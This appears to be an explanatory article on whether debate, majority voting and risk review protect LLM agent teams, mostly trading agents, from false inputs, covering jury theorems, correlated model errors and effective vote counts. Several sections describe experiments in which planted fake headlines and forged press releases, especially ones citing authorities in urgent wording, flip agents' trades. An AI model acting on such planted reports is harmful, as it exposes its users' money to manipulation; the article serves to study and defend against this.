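# Whether debate, voting and risk review protect LLM decision systems from bad inputs

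## The three checks, and the difference between noise and a false input

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it a task, some memory and tools such as a news search or a price database, and by running it in a loop in which it reads, picks an action and reads the result before picking the next one. For decisions that matter, many developers have several agents discuss the decision (debate) or vote on it (voting), or have another agent review the outcome and stop it if necessary (risk review). How these three checks handle a false input is a separate question from how they handle ordinary disagreement among agents, and most of the experiments on false inputs are recent.

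Most of those experiments use trading agents. A trading agent acts on news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold, so an experimenter can count how often a planted sentence changes its decision. Trading agents also handle real money. Robinhood, the American retail broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026.

### One decision followed through a team

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) prints the log of one team's decision on whether to buy Apple shares on 19 November 2024. Four analyst agents each wrote a report, one on prices and technical indicators, one on the news, one on social media and one on the company's accounts. Two researcher agents then debated the reports, one instructed to argue for buying and the other against. In this design, a trader agent turns the debate into a proposed trade. Three risk agents, one instructed to be aggressive,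 one cautious and one neutral, discussed the risks, and a manager agent made the final decision, "Buy".

In that log, the price analyst reported a relative strength index (RSI) of 100 for 5 November. The RSI compares a share's recent rises with its recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100, and traders take a high value to mean that buyers may have pushed the price too far. A value of 100 means that the price never fell during the period covered, which is normally 14 days. But the team's data seem to have begun on 4 November, so the calculation most likely used a single day's change and the 100 was an artefact of the short series.

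The aggressive risk agent treated the high RSI readings as evidence of momentum, the cautious one treated them as a warning of a fall, and the neutral one partly agreed with both. No agent checked whether the readings were correct. The researchers also disagreed about a news report of a new smart home device from Apple. The one arguing for the purchase called the device a source of growth, and the other called it a late entry into a crowded market. The report may well have been true, but neither researcher checked it. The agents debated at length what their evidence meant, but the log contains no step that would have exposed false evidence.

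Nobody was attacking this team. Its parts recur in the experiments, so they need fixed names. In a debate, agents read one another's answers over one or more rounds and may revise their own before the decision. In a majority vote, each agent answers separately, and the most frequent answer becomes the decision. An aggregator reads the reports of several agents and writes one assessment for the agent that decides. A risk manager is an agent or an ordinary program that can approve, shrink or block a proposed action. In the Apple log, three risk agents and the manager share that job.

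Team layout means who reads whose output and who makes the final decision. Many papers call it topology or architecture. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, describes it as a graph with agents as points and arrows showing which agents can see whose output. The layout can change while the agents and their inputs stay the same. For instance, *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) takes three analysts, one each for market data, social media and news, and combines them by majority vote, by having each analyst revise its report after reading the others, or by sending all three reports to one deciding agent.

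### Three things called robustness

Designers often recommend such teams as more robust than a single agent. "Robust" covers at least three properties, and I will treat stability, accuracy and resistance to false inputs separately.

Stability means that a system gives the same answer each time it runs on the same input. LLMs are less stable than a newcomer might expect. In *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), seven commercial models traded Bitcoin over a year of past prices, with five runs per setting. Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice from a model's output, identical runs can diverge, and one early difference can alter every later trade. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports a replay in which one model was given each trading scenario three times and changed its choice in 35% of the scenarios. The changes did no measurable harm, but this is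 weak reassurance because the choices ranked only about as well as chance. *TrustTrade* (2026) documents similar divergence between agents facing identical market conditions and proposes a form of consensus as the remedy.

A stable system can still be wrong every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores stability by running each task several times, taking the share of successful runs $p$, and averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1 on that task, and so does an agent that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. The score is a sensible measure of consistency, but it can't be used as a measure of anything else, including accuracy.

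Accuracy means answering hard questions correctly, and most research on debate measures it. Tillmann's review defines problem-solving as answering a benchmark task, with the answer then compared to a known correct one. The facts in these questions are normally sound, so a team that gains ten points on such a test has become better at reasoning from good premises.

Resistance to false inputs means taking the right action when something the system reads is untrue. Rabanser and colleagues use "robustness" to mean performance that holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords an instruction. None of these makes the evidence false, and the researchers state that they did not evaluate adversarial attacks.

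Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, give the clearest case of an agent that decides consistently but does not resist false inputs. Their agent was a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which read market data and news on 15 American stocks. They first ran it ten times per stock without any false news, and the decision changed in 0 of 150 runs. Then they added one of two short false reports, that the chief executive had been arrested or that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Each report changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. Averaging those runs would not have removed the false report's effect, because they all agreed.

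More capable models did not solve the problem either, though they resisted some false inputs. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 65% of cases, compared with 44% for the larger GPT-4o and 45% for the reasoning model GPT-5. GPT-4o ignored a fake panel of price indicators every time, apparently because it also had the real indicators, but it changed its decision in 93% of cases when given the false reports about executives. GPT-5 changed its decision in 43% of cases with the false reports and 60% with the fake panel. These tests were small, covering five stocks with three repetitions.

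### Noise, shared error and corrupted sources

The same wrong trade can have different causes, and the checks act on them differently. Noise is error that varies between runs or agents, so it tends to cancel when a system pools their answers. If three agents each misread an earnings report one time in five, independently of each other, a majority will misread it about one time in ten.

Shared error is error that several agents make together because they share a model, training data or a source. Three copies of one model may all misjudge the same accounting rule. Their agreement then carries almost no information, even though it looks like confirmation. Researchers express this loss as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would be as informative as the panel. Nine agents whose mistakes nearly always coincide may have an effective number close to one.

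A corrupted source is a feed, document or message containing false or manipulated content that the agents treat as evidence. An attacker need not be involved, and the RSI of 100 appears to be such a case. When every agent reads the corrupted source, the shared error is especially hard to correct. Even agents that reasoned perfectly and independently would start from the same false premise, and there is a limit to how much voting can correct.

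Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested this with three 2026 models: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. All three sold their whole position after reading a fake headline, and did so again after reading the forged press release that in 2000 cost Emulex, an American hardware company, $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. A vote among the three would therefore have been unanimous both times. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published trading designs and found none that both checked where an item came from and compared it with other sources before acting.

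How a false input is presented also matters. In their main experiments, Wang and Saxena removed either the named authority or the urgent wording from the false arrest report. Either change cut the share of changed decisions from 100% to 0%, even though the claim stayed the same. The test used one stock and five repetitions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, it suggests that the damage came from both the false item and the models' tendency to trust items that cite an authority and sound urgent. Changing the models might alter that tendency, but the false item would remain in the input.

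### Counting a successful attack

To measure an attack, an experimenter needs to know what the system would have done anyway. That decision, taken with nothing planted, is the benign baseline. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the planted input changes the decision. In the version that Wang and Saxena use for a given item and stock,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbb{1}[d_r \neq d_0]$$

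where $d_0$ is the benign baseline, $d_r$ is the decision in run $r$ with the item planted, $R$ is the number of runs, and the bracketed term counts 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match. For their single agent a decision means the action and the number of shares.

Without an attack, a hypothetical team buys four of ten stocks and holds the other six. An experimenter then plants a false arrest report about each stock and runs each case ten times, for 100 trials in total. The team now holds the four stocks it would have bought in all 40 of their trials, and sells the other six in 30 of their 60 trials. Its decision changes in 70 of the 100 trials, so the attack success rate is 70%. Scoring the same trials against the baseline of another system that would have held all ten stocks lowers the rate to 30%, because the 40 dropped purchases no longer count as changes.

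Even a correctly chosen baseline can hide a weakness. Wang and Saxena found that planted bad news had a success rate of 0% when their agent already owned the stock. The agent would have sold anyway, so the bad news could not change its decision, and they rightly decline to call this robustness. The success rate also doesn't show the direction of the damage, because it counts any changed decision. For false reports of specific market events, they checked the direction separately and found that 474 of 543 changed decisions matched the direction of the planted item.

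### Discrimination and caution

A low attack success rate can come from discrimination or from caution. Discrimination means responding differently to true and false items of the same form, while caution means responding less to all striking items, true or false. A team that ignores every dramatic headline will have a very low attack success rate, but it will also fail to react when a chief executive really has been arrested.

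The table compares two invented teams. Each receives 100 false headlines and 100 true ones written in the same style. Both teams would hold if no headline arrived, and each true headline gives a good reason to trade.

| | Acts on the headline | Does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **False headline** | Team A: 10; Team B: 10 | Team A: 90; Team B: 90 |
| **True headline** | Team A: 12; Team B: 85 | Team A: 88; Team B: 15 |

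*Invented numbers, for illustration.*

An experiment that plants only false headlines fills in only the top row, where both teams have an attack success rate of 10%. Suppose each team replaced a single agent that acted on 90 of the false headlines and 92 of the true ones. Team A would appear to have cut successful attacks by eight ninths. But the gap between how often it acts on true and false headlines is still two percentage points, as it was for the single agent, so Team A is more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Team B's gap is 75 points.

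How much this matters depends on how common false headlines are. If four out of 200 striking headlines in a year are false, each team will act on fewer than one of them on average. But Team A will ignore about 172 of the 196 true ones, and Team B about 29. Team A's owner might accept that if a wrong trade costs far more than a missed one. But then a filter that deletes striking headlines would have much the same effect, without the expense of extra agents.

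True and false news can be very hard to tell apart by reading alone. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press account on Twitter and reported two explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. A true report of explosions could have used the same words. Wang and Saxena's central argument about defences is that a filter given only the text of one item cannot determine whether the item is true, and that if it blocks more false reports, it will tend to block more genuine ones too. They therefore ask researchers to report attack success at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning a fixed share of legitimate cases in which the defence wrongly interferes.

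That demand is right, but their own data meet it only in part. Their false-positive rate comes from ordinary runs with nothing planted, so it shows whether a defence disturbs the agent under normal conditions. To fill in the bottom row of the table, they would have needed true headlines as startling as the false ones. Few experiments on agent teams include that comparison, so there is room for doubt when a layout appears to stop an attack.

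Three questions therefore apply to every case that follows: what did the agents read, did they have anything to check it against, and would the system have treated a true item of the same form differently? For the RSI of 100 in the Apple log, the risk agents read an analyst's account of the indicator. The team had tools for fetching prices, and a longer series would have exposed the problem, but no agent had the job of looking for such problems. As far as the log shows, a genuine reading of 100 would have set off the same argument between the aggressive agent and the cautious one.

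## What a majority vote can do when every voter reads the same source

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 about groups choosing between a right and a wrong answer. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches certainty.

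List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, writes out the sum behind the theorem. For an odd number $N$ of voters,

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{h>N/2}\binom{N}{h}\,p^{h}(1-p)^{N-h}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly $h$ voters are right. Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Nine such voters reach about 90.1%, and twenty-five reach 98.3%.

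List notes that, by the same arithmetic, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows if each voter is right less than half the time. If nine voters are each right only 10% of the time, a majority of them is right about once in 1,100 votes. A trading agent usually has more than two options, so the threshold is different, but the pattern is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) cites a result that the most frequent answer converges on the right one as long as each voter picks the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

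Independence is the harder premise to meet. Agents that answer in separate calls and never see one another's answers may still not be independent, because their votes can have common causes. The encyclopedia's examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and shared working conditions. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that one of these causes was misleading, and so more likely that the next voter is wrong too.

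### Why extra voters stop helping

A correlation measures how strongly two voters' errors go together. Let $X_i$ equal 1 if voter $i$ is right and 0 otherwise. Each $X_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$. If every pair of voters has the same correlation $\rho$, each pair has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The number of right votes is the sum of the $X_i$, and its variance adds up the $N$ variances and the $N(N-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the share of voters who are right:

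$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)=p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

The right-hand form shows why extra voters stop helping. The term divided by $N$ comes from noise that the voters don't share, so it shrinks as the panel grows. The term with $\rho$ alone stays the same however many voters there are.

A panel of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent voters would have variance $p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

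$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\rho}\quad\text{as } N\to\infty$$

With a correlation of 0.3, nine voters are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Ninety-nine voters are equivalent to about 3.3, already close to the limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of LLM judges. Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.3. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports values of 0.64 to 0.93 between copies of the same small open model.

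### Nine agents and one news feed

The formula treats shared error as a single number and doesn't explain where it comes from. The following simple example uses invented numbers to show how a corrupted source can lead voters to make the same error.

Suppose several agents read one news feed, and the feed carries a false report on 10% of days. On sound days each agent makes the right decision 70% of the time. On corrupted days each is right only 10% of the time, because the false report points to the wrong trade and an agent escapes only by ignoring or misreading it. Within any one day, the agents err independently of each other. A single agent is then right with probability

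$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.1=0.64$$

The figure for a panel is Condorcet's sum computed separately for each of the two kinds of day, then averaged with the same weights.

| Voters | Right on sound days | Right on corrupted days | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 10.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 0.1% | 81.1% |
| 25 | 98.3% | under 0.001% | 88.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

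*Invented model: one shared source, corrupted on 10% of days.*

Voting with nine agents raises the overall figure from 64% to 81%. All of that gain comes from sound days. On corrupted days the vote does worse than a single agent, because one agent in ten misreads the false report and would have made the right trade, but the other eight agents on the panel outvote it. Adding more voters cannot take the panel above 90%, because the feed is sound on only 90% of days.

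Voting also changes the mix of errors. A single agent is wrong on 36 days in 100, and 9 of those are corrupted days. The panel of nine is wrong on about 19 days in 100, and 10 of those are corrupted days. False reports therefore cause a quarter of the single agent's errors and more than half of the panel's. An owner who looked only at average accuracy would see a clear improvement and might not notice that the remaining losses are now concentrated on days when someone else may have chosen what the agents read.

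An experiment that plants a false item in every trial measures only the corrupted days. In this model, it would correctly show that voting makes the system slightly easier to mislead on those days, even though voting makes the system much more accurate on ordinary questions.

### The same correlation with and without a ceiling

The common-source model also shows a weakness in the effective number of votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič give a formula for the correlation between voters who err independently once the circumstances are fixed. It is the variance of the voters' accuracy across circumstances divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is their average accuracy. Here that is 0.0324 divided by 0.2304, or about 0.14. This looks like a mild correlation, and it gives an endless panel about seven effective votes.

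Seven independent voters who are each right 64% of the time would produce a correct majority 78% of the time. But the panel with the shared feed passes 78% with nine agents and approaches 90% as more are added. The effective number was derived to match how widely the vote share varies, so it can be a poor guide to how often the majority is right.

What decides the ceiling is whether shared circumstances can push the voters below one half. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this in a general form. Let $S$ stand for everything the voters have in common, and $p(S)$ for each voter's chance of being right under those circumstances. Then

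$$\lim_{N\to\infty}P(\text{majority wrong})=P\bigl(p(S)<\tfrac12\bigr)$$

If shared circumstances make a question harder but never take $p(S)$ below one half, correlation only slows the panel down.

In a second invented panel, the agents are right 52% of the time on nine days in thirteen, when the news is hard to interpret, and 91% of the time on the other four. Their average accuracy is again 64% and their correlation is again 0.14. With nine voters, this panel is right only 69% of the time, well behind the panel with the corrupted feed. Unlike that panel, though, it would approach 100% accuracy with enough voters. Average accuracy and correlation alone cannot distinguish this panel, which reads difficult reports, from the other, which reads false ones.

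A cleverer rule than counting votes does not necessarily remove the ceiling. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study a panel in which each model has a hidden score made up of a shared random factor and a private one, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. They then allow the best possible decision rule, one that knows exactly how the errors depend on each other. Even with endlessly many models, its error rate stays at

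$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is each model's accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between the hidden scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are right 70% of the time and have a correlation of 0.3, that comes to an error rate of about 17%. The result depends on the assumed bell-shaped factor, which is sometimes bad enough to mislead most of the panel.

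### Giving each voter its own source

The obvious remedy is to stop sharing the feed. Give each of three agents its own source, and let each source carry a false report on 10% of days, independently of the others. At least two of the three sources are then corrupted with probability

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

or 2.8% of days instead of 10%. If the agents were perfect readers who always did what their source implied, the vote would be right on 97.2% of days, against 90% with one shared source. An experiment with three analysts, described later, tests the threshold behind this figure, namely that an attacker must reach two of the three.

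With the error-prone agents of the common-source model, though, separate sources do not make a panel of three more accurate. Each agent is right 64% of the time, now fully independently, and the majority is right 70.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the shared feed. With nine agents, both arrangements reach 81.1%. Separate sources help only in larger panels. Twenty-five agents with separate sources reach 92.6%, which is higher than a panel of any size can reach with the shared feed.

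Separate sources protect a small panel only if its agents read sound sources well, because with three sources there are three chances for something to be false. Exactly one of the three is corrupted on 24% of days, and the two agents with sound sources then usually both have to be right to outvote the misled one. If agents misread sound sources 30% of the time, the vote is right on only 53% of those days. If they misread them only 5% of the time, the vote would be right on 95.0% of all days with three separate sources and 89.6% with a shared one.

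The voters' sources also have to actually be separate. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who run independent tests on one patient, whose physiology may spoil every test in the same way. Similarly, three news sites that rewrite the same agency report count as one source here.

### The theorem of Dietrich and List

Philosophers worked out the general result before panels of LLM agents existed. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) starts from the fact that jurors see only the evidence presented in court, not the crime itself, and that adding jurors does not add evidence. In the paper's example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If the jurors believe the hair could only have got there with its owner, twelve more jurors looking at the same hair won't help.

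A jury example shows why Condorcet's independence assumption fails when every voter reads the same source. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would conclude that the evidence must be misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. If the votes were independent in Condorcet's sense, the first ten would not change what you expected from the eleventh.

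Their model therefore places the body of evidence, $E$, between the true state of the world, $X$, and the votes. It has three premises.

The *Common Signal* premise is that the truth affects the votes only through the common evidence. This fits most LLM panels closely. For example, a model can learn whether a chief executive was arrested this morning only from what it reads today, because its training ended earlier. The premise fails if one agent has access to a source outside the common evidence, such as a court register.

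The premise *Independence Given the Evidence* holds that jurors who see the same evidence may interpret it differently, and that their misinterpretations are independent. One juror may take the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt. Copies of one model meet this premise only in the narrow sense that random choices differ between runs. They also share tendencies in how they interpret text, such as giving weight to named authorities, and different models may share them too. Applying the theorem would then require counting those tendencies among the shared circumstances, as the encyclopedia does with shared perspectives, and this would normally lower the ceiling on the majority's accuracy.

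Dietrich and List's assumption of *Competence Given the Evidence* compares each juror with an ideal observer, who does not know the truth but draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. For every possible body of evidence, each juror must have a more than 50% chance of agreeing with that observer. The chance can vary, for example from 95% when the evidence is overwhelming to 55% when it is confusing. Condorcet instead required each juror to match the truth more than half the time.

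These premises imply that, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1. The probability that the majority is *right* therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, meaning that the ideal observer would draw the correct conclusion from it.

The proof starts with a single, fixed body of evidence. Given that evidence, the votes are independent, and each agrees with the ideal observer with some probability above one half. By the law of large numbers, the majority in a large enough jury will almost surely agree with the ideal observer too. This holds for every body of evidence, so it also holds on average. A large enough jury will therefore almost surely reach the same verdict as the ideal observer, even when that verdict is wrong.

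The news-feed model is an example. On the 10% of days when the feed is corrupted, it would mislead even an ideal reader who had no other source. The agents agree with that reader 90% of the time on corrupted days and 70% of the time on sound days. Both rates are above one half, so the limit on the majority's accuracy is 90%, the share of days when the feed is sound.

Earlier work had already dropped independence, for example by letting jurors copy an opinion leader. Dietrich and List point out that the majority in those models still approached certainty, usually more slowly, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. In their own model, the majority's accuracy approaches a ceiling below certainty. Two of their notes extend this result. First, it holds when jurors see only part of the evidence, as long as nobody uses anything outside it, so splitting one feed among several agents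 does not remove the ceiling. Second, it holds when jurors differ in competence, provided their average competence stays above one half as the jury grows. Their model counts deliberation as part of the evidence, and deliberation by itself brings in no new facts from outside.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

An owner who sees nine agents agree will naturally trust the decision more than one that passed by five votes to four. Under Condorcet's premises this is sound. List shows that the size of the margin is what counts: with both answers equally likely beforehand, a majority of $h$ against $k$ is right with probability

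$$\frac{p^{\,h-k}}{p^{\,h-k}+(1-p)^{\,h-k}}$$

For nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote would be right 99.95% of the time.

With shared evidence, Dietrich and List obtain a much weaker result. Let $r$ be the probability that a claim is true before anyone looks at the evidence, $p_1$ the probability that the evidence points the right way if the claim is true, and $p_0$ the same probability if it is false. They assume here that jurors are equally good at interpreting every body of evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that a unanimously accepted claim is true approaches

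$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-r}{r}\cdot\dfrac{1-p_0}{p_1}}$$

If the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and the claim started with even odds, unanimous acceptance raises its probability to 90%. A court that required 95% could never convict, and Dietrich and List remark that even ten million unanimous jurors would not be enough. Most startling headlines are about unlikely events, and for unlikely claims the result is worse. If a claim had one chance in ten of being true, unanimous acceptance raises its probability only to 50%.

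In the news-feed model, a unanimous vote is even less reliable. All nine agents agree on the right decision on 3.6% of days and on the wrong one on 3.9%, so a unanimous decision is right only 48% of the time, compared with 92% for a seven-to-two vote. The agents are more likely to be unanimous when the report is false, because they follow a false report 90% of the time but interpret a sound one correctly only 70% of the time.

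Wang and Saxena's single agent was at least as consistent as assumed here when it read the false reports about executives, so the assumption is less artificial than it may sound. An alarm triggered by unanimity would also go off for a true and unmistakable report, when acting quickly matters most.

### Voters who know better

This argument assumes that the agents know nothing that would make them doubt the false report, and the main objection to applying the theorem is that they might. An LLM has been trained on a lot of text about how companies announce bad news, so it may detect that a press release has the wrong format or that the named regulator has no power to make arrests. Some agents in a panel may know these things when others don't.

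Dietrich and List's definitions answer part of the objection. Their ideal observer knows how likely such a text would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. If a forgery contains a mistake that this observer would notice, the evidence is not misleading in their sense, so it doesn't count towards the ceiling. But the competence premise then becomes much harder to meet, because each agent, or at least the average agent, must notice the mistake more than half the time. If most agents overlook it, a large majority will be wrong even though the ideal observer could have reached the right answer from the same evidence.

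The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises, independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed all the circumstances the voters share, down to the particular evidence. But most people will go wrong in some of the situations this produces, such as those where witnesses seem honest but are lying. A panel that is competent on news in general can still be incompetent on well-made forgeries.

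A majority vote can be wrong on most corrupted days even when several voters recognise the false reports. Suppose that some of the nine agents sharing a feed recognise every false report, while the rest are still right on 10% of corrupted days. With one such expert, the majority is right on 0.5% of corrupted days, although the expert alone would have been right on all of them. The majority's accuracy rises to 11% with three experts, 41% with four and 100% with five.

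The result is similar if every agent has some chance of noticing. If each agent is right 99% of the time on sound days and 40% on corrupted ones, a single agent is right 93.1% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is right 93.5% of the time, but a vote of nine is right only 92.7% of the time, and larger panels decline towards 90%. Voting gains little on sound days because agents rarely make mistakes then, and on corrupted days the agents that notice the false report are usually outvoted. If each agent noticed 60% of false reports, adding voters would keep raising accuracy towards 100%. The objection therefore holds only when most of the panel can recognise the forgery.

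The ceiling no longer applies when an agent has evidence from outside the common source. An agent that checks a court register and finds no arrest has a second source, rather than a better interpretation of the feed, so Common Signal no longer holds. But in a plain count it still has one vote against eight, so either the other agents have to learn what it found or the decision rule has to give its vote more weight.

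Agents also have to distinguish false reports from true ones, rather than just be cautious. An agent that knows only that most reports of explosions at the White House are false will reject a true one as well. In Dietrich and List's terms, such scepticism raises $p_0$ and lowers $p_1$.

Comparing the agents' reasons instead of counting their answers can keep a well-informed minority from being outvoted. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditor that finds the step where the agents' arguments diverge and judges which continuation has better support. On grade-school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time, while a majority vote would by definition always fail. However, the problem text was sound, and the auditor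 could check a disputed calculation by redoing it. It cannot check a reported arrest that way, and if all the agents accept a false report, their arguments don't diverge at that step, so the auditor has no disagreement there to examine.

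## Panels of different models that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its tendencies, so designers who want independent votes often mix models from several companies. These models have different training data and methods, so their mistakes might differ too. Researchers can check this by giving the models sound inputs and questions with known answers. If the models still get the same questions wrong, the panel has a problem even before a corrupted source adds to it.

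In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models acted as judges, labelling text in place of human reviewers. In the main task, they decided whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a man is tuning a guitar" neither implies nor rules out "a man is giving a concert".

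Kohli drew 1,000 items from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each item, and treated the most common human label as correct. The labellers had disagreed little on a third of the items, moderately on another third and a lot on the rest.

### From nine votes to about two

Kohli recorded whether each judge disagreed with the human majority on each of 1,000 items, and counted each disagreement as an error. The correlation between two judges' errors, measured by the phi coefficient, averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. The average judge was wrong on 32% of items. Two judges would both be wrong on about 11% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 19% at the correlation Kohli found.

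At that correlation, the formula gives the panel of nine 2.18 effective votes. A panel of five already has 1.96, and no number of similar judges would reach 2.6.

Kohli also directly estimated how much accuracy the panel lost because its judges made the same mistakes. The study first recorded, for each correct label, how often each judge gave each possible label, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. A simulation then drew each judge's vote from these rates, independently of the other judges, and took the majority. Over 10,000 simulated votes per item, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, a gap of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.5 to 24.1).

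All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Item difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of the gap. The simulation treats the three levels of disagreement separately, which accounts for 6.8% of the gap. Ten finer levels account for 13.5%. But human disagreement is a proxy for difficulty, so a sentence pair that people find easy and every model finds hard still counts as unexplained dependence. Whether shared errors come from difficulty or something else matters little to someone relying on the panel, because the models make the same mistakes either way.

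A more serious worry is that the answer key may be unreliable. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22 the most common human label had less than half the votes. Some of the judges' answers counted as errors are defensible readings. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity cannot be the main reason they make the same mistakes.

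Kohli also reports that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of item. I would not rely on that comparison, because each simulated person's label was drawn separately from all the human labels for the item. The simulated people therefore had only the item in common, whereas members of a real committee may share much more.

### Whether the company matters

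In Kohli's panel, pairs of judges from the same company had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different companies, though this is a rough estimate because there were only two same-company pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93. This removed GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, whose errors had overlapped less with the rest of the panel than those of several other companies' leading models.

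Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found this pattern on a much larger scale. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas Kohli's correlation measures only whether two judges fail on the same items. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

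They then used a regression to estimate what makes a pair agree on wrong answers. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would rise to about 74%, while a shared company would add only two points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which lists open models, higher accuracy in both models added only about five points, while a shared company added about seven and a shared architecture about eight.

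More accurate models therefore tend to make more similar mistakes, though how much more similar depends on the set of models. A faulty answer key could explain some of this effect, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. Buying from two suppliers also does not guarantee two different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two.

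Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option legal questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When the researchers grouped the models by how often their answers matched, the strongest models formed one cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company.

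The models had no internet access, and some of the hardest questions required information they lacked, which voting could not supply. Of the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly, two concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data.

### Ten copies of one model

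Many agent teams give one model several roles instead of mixing models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, trade on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of five to forty agents were about equally accurate.

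The agents behind the figure of 1.4 answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They did not predict future events, although the figure has circulated as a fact about AI forecasters. The choice of test may raise the correlation, because models learn the same misconceptions from the same kind of text. The figure is also for copies of one model. The correlation between four small models from different developers was 0.40, so ten such agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

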